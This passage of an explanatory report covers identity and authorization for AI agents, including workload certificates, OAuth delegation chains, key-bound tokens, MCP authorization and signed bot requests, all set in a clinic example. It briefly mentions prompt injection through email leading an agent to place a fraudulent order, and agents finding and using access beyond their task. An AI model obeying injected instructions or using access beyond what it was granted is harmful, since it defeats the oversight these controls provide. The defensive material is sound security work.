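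The clinic can limit such tracking by giving the agent a different identifier at each outside service and keeping the list that connects them private. OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in, already offers "pairwise" identifiers of this kind for people. But two suppliers who suspect the same agent of fraud then cannot compare their records without the clinic's help. The clinic can also use more than one level of identification, showing suppliers its own name and an order number while recording the model version, the instance and the nurse's request in its own logs.

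### Issuing a credential with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A program that needs a secret to obtain its credentials has to keep that secret somewhere, and a thief can copy it from there. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards that avoids this by relying on facts about the running program. SPIRE is software that implements these standards. It has a central server, which acts as a certificate authority, and a small helper program on every computer. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, although it involves no AI. At the clinic, the process would go like this:

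1. An administrator chooses an identifier, such as `spiffe://clinic.example/supply-agent`. The first part, `clinic.example`, is the trust domain, which covers all the programs that this authority vouches for.
2. The administrator registers the conditions for receiving that identifier. The program might have to run on the pharmacy server, under a user account called "supply", from a file with a certain hash.
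3. The helper proves to the server which computer it is on. In a rented data centre, it can present a document that the cloud provider signed for that machine. On the clinic's own hardware, it can use a security chip or a single-use code.
4. The agent's software asks the helper for its identity over a connection that exists only inside the computer. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end, then compares the account, file and hash with the registered conditions.
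5. If they match, the helper creates a key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server signs a certificate that ties this key to the identifier. The helper passes the certificate and the private key to the agent's software, and the private key never leaves the computer.
6. By default, the certificate expires after an hour. About halfway through, the helper obtains a new key and certificate, so nobody has to remember to renew them.

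The agent can now connect to the stock database using mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, and each signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key.

An intruder who controls the pharmacy server's operating system can defeat these checks, because the helper relies on information from the operating system. The checks also cover less of an AI agent than of an ordinary program. The agent's behaviour depends on its model and instructions as well as its code, and if the clinic rents the model, the provider can replace it without changing any file that SPIRE checks. If one program runs ten agents in one process, SPIRE gives all ten the same identity.

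### The IETF's draft for AI agents

The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is turning SPIFFE's approach into general internet standards. A workload is a running instance of software with a specific purpose. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that an AI agent is a workload that keeps calling a model and tools until it reaches a stopping condition. On this view, most of what agents need already exists. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a first-person account of how that draft came about, complains that each new proposal for agent identity was reinventing token formats, and argues that the missing work is assembling existing standards rather than creating new ones.

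WIMSE adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft in September 2026, so the details of the July text may still change. The group works slowly. Under the charter reproduced in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, it was to send its main token format to the IETF's leadership in March 2025, but API Evangelist, which tracks such standards, counts eight revisions of the group's architecture document and no finished standards.

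Under the July draft, every agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which stays the same for as long as that workload identity exists and can be a SPIFFE identifier. The agent's credential must tie the identifier to a cryptographic key and have an expiry time. Before issuing or renewing a credential, the issuer should assess the agent's software and the environment it runs in. The evidence can include where the software came from, so the clinic could refuse a certificate to an agent whose model had failed its signature check. But Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to each organisation. One company could follow the draft by examining only the user account, while another requires proof from a security chip, so a supplier should find out which checks a company uses before relying on its certificates.

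The draft includes one rule specific to AI, which forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. The software around the model holds the key and adds the credential to each request after the model has chosen an action. Instructions injected through an email then can't make the model reveal the key, because the model doesn't have it. They can still lead the model to place a bad order, as in the case of the fraudulent shop.

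The draft recommends mutual TLS where it works, but companies often put proxies between the agent and the database. A proxy ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. In that case, the agent's software can sign each request, so that the proof of identity travels with the request. Signing requests brings back the danger of replay, which the receiver has to prevent with short expiry times and numbers that it accepts only once.

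Carleton (2026) argues in *Workload Authorization Grant* that so many agents share credentials because of how companies divide up work. Staff create an agent for a chat channel or a software project, but they usually have no authority to set up its access to outside services. The company therefore gives all its agents one credential, so the services can't tell which agent did what.

Carleton proposes that an administrator tell each service once to trust the platform that hosts the company's agents. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, which the service accepts even if it has not seen that agent before. The agent's identifier stays the same if someone renames the agent, and the platform never reassigns it to another agent. In the draft's example, the statement expires after 300 seconds. This would remove a lot of paperwork, but the agents have no keys of their own, so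 a thief can use a stolen statement until it expires. An intruder on the platform could also invent agents. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as personal and exploratory. The draft lists theft of these statements and dependence on the platform among the security questions still to be written up.

### API keys, bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer's software. Anyone who sends the string gets access, so the key doesn't prove who is calling. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, meaning a popular solution that causes more problems than it solves. Fisher notes that these keys usually give access to everything the service offers. A bearer token also works for anyone who presents it, but it expires and its issuer can restrict what it allows.

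To see how much the expiry time matters, let a credential last for a time *L* and suppose that it leaks at a random moment *t* during that time, with every moment equally likely. It remains usable for *L* − *t*, and the average of this is

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2

A leaked 90-day key therefore stays usable for 45 days on average, almost 13,000 times as long as a 10-minute token, which stays usable for 5 minutes. The gap is even wider if the thief is slow. If an employee pastes a log file containing the credential into a public forum and a criminal finds it a week later, a 90-day key still works with a probability of 83/90, or about 92%, but a 10-minute token will certainly have expired.

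These averages assume that nobody notices the leak and that the agent uses each credential until it expires. SPIRE replaces its one-hour certificates after half an hour, so the one in use always has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and a thief could use its key for 45 minutes on average. Early replacement also gives the clinic at least half an hour to repair a broken certificate server before its agent stops working, which is longer than it would have with 10-minute tokens.

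Even 5 minutes is plenty of time for a program to copy a mailbox, and an attacker who stays on the clinic's server can steal each new token as it arrives. It is safer to make the token useless without a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing access tokens to software. The agent's software creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token. The server that issues the token puts a hash of that public key into it. For every later request, the software sends the token, the public key and a fresh proof:

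proof = Sign(private key, [method, address, time, unique number, H(token)])

The method is the type of request, such as reading or writing, and the address is that of the service. The service verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the hash in the token. It rejects a proof that is too old or that belongs to a different address, and it can store the unique numbers to detect reused proofs. Someone who finds only the token in a log cannot use it. But the proof does not cover the content of the request. A criminal who controls a proxy between the clinic and the supplier could change "5 boxes" to "50 boxes", and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent's software has to sign the order as well.

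*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to bind a token, using mutual TLS. The token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, and the service compares it with the certificate on the current connection. The agent doesn't have to sign each request, but the method works poorly with proxies, and somebody has to manage certificates for every agent. Mutual TLS makes sense inside the clinic's own network, where SPIRE already supplies the certificates, and DPoP makes sense for outside suppliers that support it.

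Both methods fail if the thief copies the private key along with the token. A security chip can hold the key and produce signatures without releasing it, so an intruder can use the key only while they have access to the machine.

### How agents authenticate in practice

In practice, many agents lack this. IAMDevBox, a website about identity management, reports on an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The figures appear to come from Astrix Security, which sells protection for such credentials and so benefits from alarming results. They also give every published server equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. Some servers may have less need of OAuth because they run on their owner's laptop rather than on the internet.

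In the August post, Fisher describes five bad habits that have returned with agents. People share their passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys and tokens that last for months. They also leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Organisations grant access far beyond the task, and an agent may find and use the extra access to finish its work. Employees run agents under their own accounts on their own computers, so nobody can tell from the records which commands were the agent's.

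The last habit is relying too much on human approval. An agent that constantly asks for permission teaches its user to click "allow" without reading. Criminals already exploit the same weakness by sending people login prompts until they approve one. Fisher also warns about a feature of the Model Context Protocol called elicitation, which allows requests to the user for more information during a task. If that information is a password, the agent can impersonate the user afterwards.

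The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry and gives no numbers, so it cannot show how common each habit is. But it plausibly explains them by pointing out that sharing a password is the fastest way to get an agent working. Fisher concludes that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". The clinic can apply this by making SPIRE part of the standard way to start an agent, so that employees have to do extra work to use an API key instead.

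NIST has not yet produced a standard that the clinic could follow. Booth and colleagues took comments on their February concept paper until 2 April. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub for further material. (The concept paper used "AI" instead of "SI", which stands for super intelligence.) NIST has yet to release a draft project description and has not committed to building a working demonstration. Booth and three co-authors published their design tenets on 27 October, as the second post in the series that began with Fisher's.

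### Replacing signatures with post-quantum ones

Certificates and key-bound tokens are secure only if nobody can calculate a private key from its public key. The most common signature methods, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and finding discrete logarithms, respectively. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but anyone who did could calculate the private key of the clinic's certificate authority and issue certificates for any agent. Renewing the agents' certificates every hour would not help, since the authority's own key may stay in use for ten years.

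An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the means exist, so secrets that must be kept for a long time are already at risk. Forged signatures become a threat only when somebody can make them, but from then on every device that accepts the old signature method is vulnerable. The clinic should therefore start with the keys that are hardest to replace, such as the one its robot uses to check software updates.

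NIST has standardised replacements for quantum-vulnerable methods, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys. The security of both relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lays out NIST's plan for the switch. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), US federal agencies should switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and NIST will disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035.

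In December 2026, two discoveries made with AI put pressure on that timetable. The first, published by Anthropic, weakens the mathematics behind the replacement algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic does not consider the method a practical threat but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it was still confident in its standards.

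The second discovery concerns cryptography in current use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic safe. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public and have found no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods.

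Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reported a day later that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The clinic therefore cannot know whether its own certificates are affected. But the two companies have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and because they know what they found, this is a better guide to the seriousness of the findings than the rumours about particular algorithms.

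Official advice differs in urgency. The US National Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to list every public-key method they use, modernise how they issue certificates, and deal with equipment that nobody can update. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends "a measured approach" to the switch for most users, but wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up. A clinic holds sensitive data, so his advice to speed up applies to it.

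Short-lived credentials make the change easier for the agent. Once the software on both sides supports the new method and trusts a new authority key, the clinic can change the certificate server's settings, and every agent will have a new certificate within the hour. The main difficulty is signature size. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A DPoP proof includes both a signature and a public key, so in text form it would grow to more than 5,000 characters per request, close to the limits many web servers set.

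The robot is a harder case because manufacturers sometimes build the key and method for checking software updates permanently into a chip. If the method fails, an attacker could install their own software, and the clinic would have to replace the hardware. Before buying a robot, the clinic should ask whether the manufacturer can change both the key and the method.

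## Passing a user's authority to an agent

The clinic's agent can now prove which program it is, but its certificate gives it no right to order dressings or send the robot to a ward. The nurse holds those rights and has to pass some of them to the agent.

### Impersonation and delegation

With impersonation, an agent acting for a nurse uses the nurse's password, or a browser where the nurse is already logged in, so the log shows only the nurse. The agent can also use everything in the account, such as the staff rota and patients' files. With delegation, the nurse gives the agent only part of this authority, and the log shows both the nurse and the agent.

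Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. This impersonation is hardest to detect when agents click through web pages, because they bypass the controls that services apply to programs.

### OAuth, from request to expiry

OAuth lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Version 2.1, still a draft, tightens the rules of version 2.0. At the clinic, the nurse is the "resource owner" and the agent's software is the "client". The ordering service is the "resource server", OAuth's term for whatever the client wants to use. The clinic's login service acts as the "authorization server", which issues the tokens. An order would go like this:

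1. The agent's software contacts the ordering service without a token. The service refuses, and its reply includes the permission required and the location of the login service.
2. The software picks a long random number *v*, keeps it secret and computes its hash, *c* = H(*v*). It then opens the login service in the nurse's browser and passes along *c*, the permission it wants and the address of the ordering service.
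3. The nurse logs in, reads a page that describes the request, and consents. The password goes only to the login service.
4. The login service sends a single-use code back through the browser. The software returns this code together with *v*, and the login service issues an access token only if H(*v*) equals *c*.
5. The software sends the token along with the order. The ordering service checks the token and accepts the order.
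6. Ten minutes later, the token expires. The software can ask the nurse again, or it can use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that only the login service accepts, to get a new access token.

The random number protects the code on its way through the browser. Another program on the nurse's computer might intercept the code, but could not redeem it without *v*, which it could not work out from *c*.

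### What the token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named fields with the issuer's signature. The issuer usually does not encrypt them, so anyone who holds one can read it. The agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.clinic.example",
  "sub": "nurse-27",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://clinic.example/supply-agent" },
  "aud": "orders.clinic.example",
  "iat": 1796630400,
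  "exp": 1796631000,
  "jti": "order-token-5831",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "supply_order",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "500.00" }
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What happens if the ordering service ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the clinic's login service | It may accept tokens from an issuer it has no reason to trust |
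| `sub` | The subject, whose authority the agent is using | Nobody knows which member of staff is behind the order |
| `act` | The actor, which is using that authority | The log shows only the nurse, as with impersonation |
| `aud` | The audience, the service that should accept the token | A token for the price list also works for orders |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 08:00 and 08:10 UTC on 7 December 2026 | A stolen token works indefinitely |
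| `jti` | A serial number | It cannot link several uses of one token |
| `authorization_details` | The permitted action and its limit | The agent can order anything the nurse can |

The last field comes from Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that the IETF finished in 2023. In basic OAuth, a permission is a short label called a scope, such as `orders:create`, which has no separate place for an amount. RAR adds structured details, but each service defines its own, so an outside supplier would not know what `supply_order` means unless its programmers and the clinic's had agreed on the term.

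The token doesn't track spending either. After an order for €310, it still contains a limit of €500, so the ordering service has to record that only €190 is left. If the service keeps a separate total for each token's serial number, the agent can spend another €500 with every new token. With a new token every ten minutes, it could spend €24,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the clinic intends a limit of €500 a day, the service must add up the agent's orders for that day across all tokens.

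### Who vouches for the delegation?

In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed that an agent present three tokens. The user's ID token, *U*, is the one that login services already issue when someone logs in. The agent's ID token, *A*, identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The delegation token is new. It contains hashes of the other two, the limits of the agent's authority and an expiry time, and the user signs it:

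*d* = [H(*U*), H(*A*), limits, expiry]

*s* = Sign(user's private key, *d*)

The service first checks that *U* and *A* come from a login provider it trusts and are still valid. It then verifies the user's signature on *d*, hashes *U* and *A*, and compares the results with the hashes in *d*. This comparison prevents an attacker from combining the nurse's delegation with another agent's ID token. Finally, the service checks the expiry time, whether the user has withdrawn the delegation, and whether the request is within the limits. Because a thief could copy all three documents, the service should also make the sender prove that it holds the agent's private key, as with key-bound tokens.

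South and colleagues illustrate the value of the agent's token with a diagnostic agent that can read only text. A physician's portal gives the agent a patient's whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video but makes a recommendation anyway, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the token had stated that the agent can read only text, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

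The proposal has practical drawbacks. Few people have a private key for signing such documents. The user's ID token may also give an outside supplier more information about the nurse than the supplier needs. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) notes that ID tokens are meant only for the issuer and the application the user logs in to, whereas South and colleagues would have agents show them to other services. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which let the holder reveal only selected facts. But developers would then have to rebuild functions that login systems already have, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

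The OpenID Foundation's paper appeared nine months later with Tobin South as lead editor. It favours a single access token that names the user and the agent separately, like the clinic's token above. This fits more easily into existing software, but the token doesn't include the nurse's own signature, so the ordering service has to trust that the login service obtained the nurse's consent.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, worked out how to get that consent for a particular agent. The client names the agent when it sends the user to the login service. To redeem the resulting code, the client must also present a token that authenticates the agent. The login service checks that the token matches the named agent, so a different agent cannot use a permission that the nurse gave to the supply agent. The draft recommends that the consent page name the agent, but does not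 require the login service to show a consent page.

No IETF working group adopted the draft, and it expired in February 2026. Microsoft has a comparable method in its Entra Agent ID product. WorkOS, a login software company that supported South's work on the OpenID paper, says Microsoft's method is in production and works well with other Microsoft products, but uses token fields specific to Microsoft.

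### Access to another company's application

Suppose the clinic keeps its stock list in another company's online application. Nurses log in through the clinic's login service, but the agent would normally need separate consent from each nurse. The clinic's login service would have no record of these consents, so an administrator could not easily control them.

The identity assertion grant, which Parecki and colleagues describe, uses the existing trust between the two companies. When the nurse logs in to the agent's application, the application receives an ID token. It sends this token to the clinic's login service and requests a grant for the stock application. If the clinic's rules allow it, the login service issues a short signed document addressed to the stock company's authorization server. That server applies its own rules and exchanges the document for an access token, without showing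 the nurse a second consent page.

In the draft's examples, the grant is valid for 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), but the access token it produces lasts 24 hours. With these settings, blocking the nurse's account at the clinic would not immediately end the agent's access to the stock list.

The grant also has a gap that matters more for agents than for ordinary applications. A request can include a token that identifies the agent, but Parecki and colleagues do not define how the login service should check that token or whether the resulting grant should name the agent. They warn that someone might combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token to exaggerate what that agent may do. They also point out that identifying the application does not identify the actor. If ten agents run in one application, the stock company might not be able to tell them apart.

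Companies have started to use the grant despite this gap. In June 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol declared an extension based on the grant stable. Okta was the first supported login provider, and Asana, Atlassian and Figma were among the first services. Anthropic added support in its clients, as did Microsoft in Visual Studio Code. An administrator approves a service once, and employees are then connected to it when they log in. Their access depends on their groups and roles.

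A person's role can give an agent more access than its task requires. A nurse's role may cover the whole stock list and many kinds of order, even when the agent only needs to check one item. Central approval spares the nurse repeated consent pages and gives the clinic a single record of who has access. But the clinic still has to limit the agent's access to what the task requires, because the nurse's role doesn't.

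### A chain from the nurse to the robot

A box of dressings now has to reach ward 3. The agent passes this job to the robot's controller, a program that plans routes and sends commands to the robot. If the agent handed over its own token, the controller could use every right the token grants, including the right to spend €500. The controller should receive only the right to deliver the box to ward 3 before 14:00.

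Token exchange, an OAuth extension finished in 2020, makes this possible. The agent's software sends its token to the login service and asks for a narrower one for the controller. The new token still has the nurse as its subject, but the controller is now the current actor. The agent appears inside the `act` field as the previous actor:

```
"sub": "nurse-27",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://clinic.example/robot-controller",
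  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://clinic.example/supply-agent" }
}
```

The authority should shrink at both hops, for example like this:

| | Nurse's own rights | Agent's token | Controller's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Order, deliver, read patients' files | Order, deliver | Deliver |
| Spending limit | €500 | €500 | €0 |
| Destinations | All wards | Wards 2 and 3 | Ward 3 |
| Latest delivery | 18:00 | 16:00 | 14:00 |

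Let *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the sets of everything that the nurse, the agent and the controller may do. A verifier has to establish that

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀

With fields like these, it can compare the columns row by row. Each action and destination must also appear in the column to the left, and no amount may be higher and no time later than the one there. Every row has to pass, so a request for delivery to ward 4 by 13:00 would fail because of the new destination, despite the earlier time. Programmers also have to be careful with missing fields, because a token with no latest delivery time allows more than one with a limit of 16:00, even though it has fewer fields.

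The delivery time needs its own field because an expiry time limits only when the robot may accept a command. If the token had only an expiry time of 14:00, the robot could accept a command at 13:59 and arrive at 14:10.

The token exchange standard leaves the new token's authority to the login service's own rules, which may or may not include these comparisons. The robot sees the final permission and the names of earlier actors, but not what those actors were allowed to do, so it must rely on the login service to make the comparisons.

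*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token with enough history for the robot to check both hops itself. For the first hop, the token records what the nurse saw on the consent page and how and when the nurse agreed, and it includes the login service's signature. For the second, an entry names the agent and the controller and refers to the narrower policy. The agent signs this entry and the login service countersigns it, so neither can alter it alone.

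The robot verifies these signatures, checks that the agent in the entry is the one the nurse authorized, and compares the controller's policy with the agent's. It also checks that the program sending the command is the controller named at the end of the chain. It cannot confirm that *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀, because the nurse's full permissions are recorded only in the clinic's own systems, not in the token.

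Liu and colleagues write policies in Rego, a language for rules such as "allow if the amount is at most 50". Rego is more flexible than a fixed set of fields, but its policies are harder to compare. Two rules can look different and still permit the same actions, and if a rule language is expressive enough, no procedure can compare every pair of rules. Fixed fields are safer for the clinic's few kinds of task.

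These methods need a login service that the agent can reach. South also describes tokens that their holder can narrow without contacting anyone. One kind, called a macaroon, uses a message authentication code (MAC), which works like a hash but requires a secret key. The issuer computes the first code from its key *K*, and each holder can add a restriction and compute a new code from the previous one:

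*s*₀ = MAC(*K*, token number)

*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "ward 3 only")

*s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, "before 14:00")

The agent gives the controller the token number, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. A robot that has *K* repeats the calculation and compares the result with *s*₂. The controller can add another restriction, but it cannot remove the deadline, because that would require *s*₁. Because the robot checks the token itself, deliveries would continue if the connection to the login service failed. But withdrawing such a token is difficult, because the issuer may not know who has received a copy. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, and one use would be enough for the controller.

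Chains also form inside a single system. The ordering service may call a budget service, which calls the accounts database. If each service uses only its own credential, the database receives no evidence that a nurse's request started the process. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token that carries the identities of the user and the software, and the details of the authorization, through all these calls. The token works only within one trusted domain, such as the clinic's own network, so it would not carry this information to an outside supplier.

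### Authorization in MCP

The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, applies OAuth to agents and their tools. An MCP client in the agent's software acts as the OAuth client, and each MCP server acts as a resource server. The steps match those for the nurse's order. But authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification does not cover tools that run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it directly. Those tools get their credentials from their environment, for instance from a setting on the computer.

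The strictest rules concern a token's audience, the service it was issued for. The client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. If a malicious price-list tool saved the tokens that the clinic's agent sends it and tried them at the ordering service, the ordering service would reject them because their audience field names the price-list tool. For the same reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing an agent's token on to another service. If the price-list tool needs data from a supplier, it must get its own token from the supplier's authorization server.

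Another rule addresses the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many agents to an outside service under one client name. Once the nurse has approved that name, the service may skip its consent page the next time, even if an attacker's program started the request. Such a server must therefore get the user's consent for each client that registers with it.

MCP's procedure for adding permissions during a task is less strict. When an agent lacks a permission, the server refuses the request and lists the scopes the agent needs. The client should then request a token with both its old scopes and the new ones. This saves the nurse from approving the same scope repeatedly, but the agent's authority grows as it works. If the agent checks prices, places an order and then arranges a delivery at one server, it may hold permission for all three during the last step, when it needs only the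 delivery permission. The clinic could avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow token.

The core MCP specification also does not require a token to name the agent as a separate actor, and it allows ordinary bearer tokens. A service that follows the specification may therefore be unable to determine from the token whether the nurse or the agent made a request. The clinic has to add the `act` field and key-bound tokens itself.

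### Are existing standards enough?

Critics argue that OAuth was built for a person who is present to consent and for one application that then uses the permission. Senarath and Dissanayaka object that the standard methods do not treat the agent as a separate party when the user consents. Rosenberg and White's *AAuth* (2025), a draft due to expire in April 2026, proposes a new way for agents to obtain tokens.

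The defenders reply, as in IDPro's account, that developers need only assemble existing parts. Tabata (2026) makes a similar case in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, arguing that the six changes to authorization in the July version of MCP apply familiar OAuth practices and do not require a new identity model. Several defenders helped write the extensions they recommend, so they have expertise but also a stake in the answer.

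South and colleagues point out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user went offline, and refresh tokens make this possible, so the objection about presence is only partly right. The harder case is an agent that needs a new permission after the nurse has gone home. An extension called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the login service send the request to the nurse's phone while the agent continues with other work. This solves the technical problem, but a nurse who receives many requests may approve them without reading them.

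The objection about single hops is stronger when a chain extends beyond the clinic. Within the clinic, one login service can issue every token and compare each with the previous one. But the clinic's agent might ask a supplier's agent to arrange delivery, and that agent might book a courier. Under the identity assertion grant, the supplier may not reuse the clinic's grant at the courier's server. It needs a new one from a login provider that the courier trusts, or some other method. No finished extension gives the courier a standard way to check that the authority shrank at each step. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer agreed to, cover only the purchase.

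| Extension | What it adds for agents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Replaces a token with one for the next actor | Finished |
| CIBA | Asks an absent user for approval | Finished |
| RAR | Limits such as amounts and destinations | Finished |
| OAuth 2.1 | Stricter basic rules | Draft, already the basis of MCP authorization |
| Identity assertion grant | Access across companies without separate consent pages | Draft, already in use |
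| Transaction tokens | Carry the user and context through internal calls | Draft, with working group consensus |
| Signed delegation chains | Let the receiver check each hop | Individual draft |
| Consent for a named agent | Ties the user's consent to one agent | IETF draft expired; Microsoft uses its own method |

The specification for transaction tokens is nearly complete, and the working group of Tulshibagwale and colleagues planned to send it to the IETF's leadership this month. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a version for agents, was still an individual draft when Raut revised it in May.

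So the defenders are right about the clinic's own network, where finished standards can handle the order and the delivery. Between companies, "assembly" still involves a good deal of unfinished design. Two companies could both support RAR and token exchange and still disagree about what a spending limit means or where the agent's name belongs. Finished standards also help only those who use them, and only 8.5% of the open-source MCP servers in the survey described earlier used OAuth.

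Agents that work for several people at once remain a problem even inside the clinic. If the agent joins a ward's group chat, a doctor may ask it for information that a porter in the same chat has no right to see. An OAuth token normally has one subject, and South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. His paper recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In the group chat, that means the intersection of everyone's rights:

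*P*(agent) ⊆ *P*(doctor) ∩ *P*(nurse) ∩ *P*(porter)

This is safe, but it makes the agent less useful with every person who joins. The clinic could instead have the agent answer the doctor in a private chat, using a token whose only subject is the doctor.

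## Identifying an agent to outside websites, shops and people

The clinic's login service can confirm the agent's identity only to systems that trust the clinic. A shop that has never dealt with the clinic receives only a request for its price list from an unfamiliar address. The shop has to work out whether the sender is a person, an agent acting with somebody's permission, or a hostile bot that copies prices or tests stolen card numbers.

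### Why detecting bots is not enough

Websites have long treated automation as a warning sign. They look for visitors who click too evenly or connect from a data centre, then block them or give them a puzzle to solve. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, objected in comments to NIST that such systems mainly block automation rather than confirm that a person has authorized it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the comments, the group wants standards that tie an agent cryptographically to the person behind it.

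Suppose a shop receives 1,000 visits, of which 900 come from people, 80 from agents with permission and 20 from hostile bots. A detector that catches 95% of automated visitors and wrongly flags 2% of people will block 76 permitted agents, 19 hostile bots and 18 people. Only 19 of the 113 blocked visitors, or 17%, are hostile. A better detector would block fewer people, but it would still block the permitted agents even though they are customers.

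A login doesn't prove that the customer is present, because an agent may be using the customer's password. Fisher considers this harder to manage with consumers than inside a company, because a business has little or no control over its customers' agents. An agent can identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that normally names the browser. But the sender can put anything there, so a hostile bot can copy the string of a respected agent.

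### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth replaces that unchecked claim with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an agent's operator, the organisation that runs it, can sign the agent's requests. The clinic would create a key pair and publish the public key in a small file at a fixed address on its own website. When the agent asks a shop for prices, its software adds a header that points to the clinic's site, and signs selected parts of the request:

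*b* = [shop's address, clinic's address, time, expiry, key's name, nonce]

*s* = Sign(clinic's private key, *b*)

The shop reads the header, fetches the public key from the clinic's site and verifies *s*. It can keep the key for later visits. The shop also checks the time, the address and the nonce, as with a DPoP proof. The underlying standard for signing web requests lets the sender include more in the signature, such as the page requested or a hash of the content. Without that hash, the signature does not protect the order.

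A successful check proves that the request came from whoever controls the clinic's web address, or from someone else who has its key. The shop then knows whom to complain to, and a bot can't easily pose as the clinic. The check doesn't show that the clinic is honest, because a criminal can buy a web address and publish a key there in minutes. The shop still needs a list of operators it trusts, or some experience with this one.

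The signature also doesn't identify the user. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way, so a shop can confirm that OpenAI runs the agent, but not which user sent it or whether that user agreed to buy anything. To confirm those, the shop needs a login, an OAuth token or a signed order.

The design works best for agents on the operator's own servers. If the agent runs in a browser on the customer's laptop, a signing key stored there is easy to copy, so the operator would have to sign each request remotely.

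Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. An earlier draft by Meunier and Major carried the IETF's notice that it had no formal standing in the standards process, and its replacement was still an individual draft in July. Between the June and 6 August versions, Meunier and Major changed the intended status from "Informational" to "Standards Track", which reflects their aim rather than an IETF decision. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells bot protection to websites, and Major works at Google, so the proposal has support from companies that can put it into use without waiting for the IETF. Those companies could also end up deciding whose agents count as respectable, which is a concern for a clinic with an unfamiliar key.

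### Paying with signed mandates

A shop that accepts an order needs to know more than who runs the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, adds mandates, signed records of what a buyer asked for and agreed to. In that first version, the clinic's purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The nurse signs an intent mandate with a key on a phone. It permits the agent to buy wound dressings for up to €500 from two named suppliers before Thursday.
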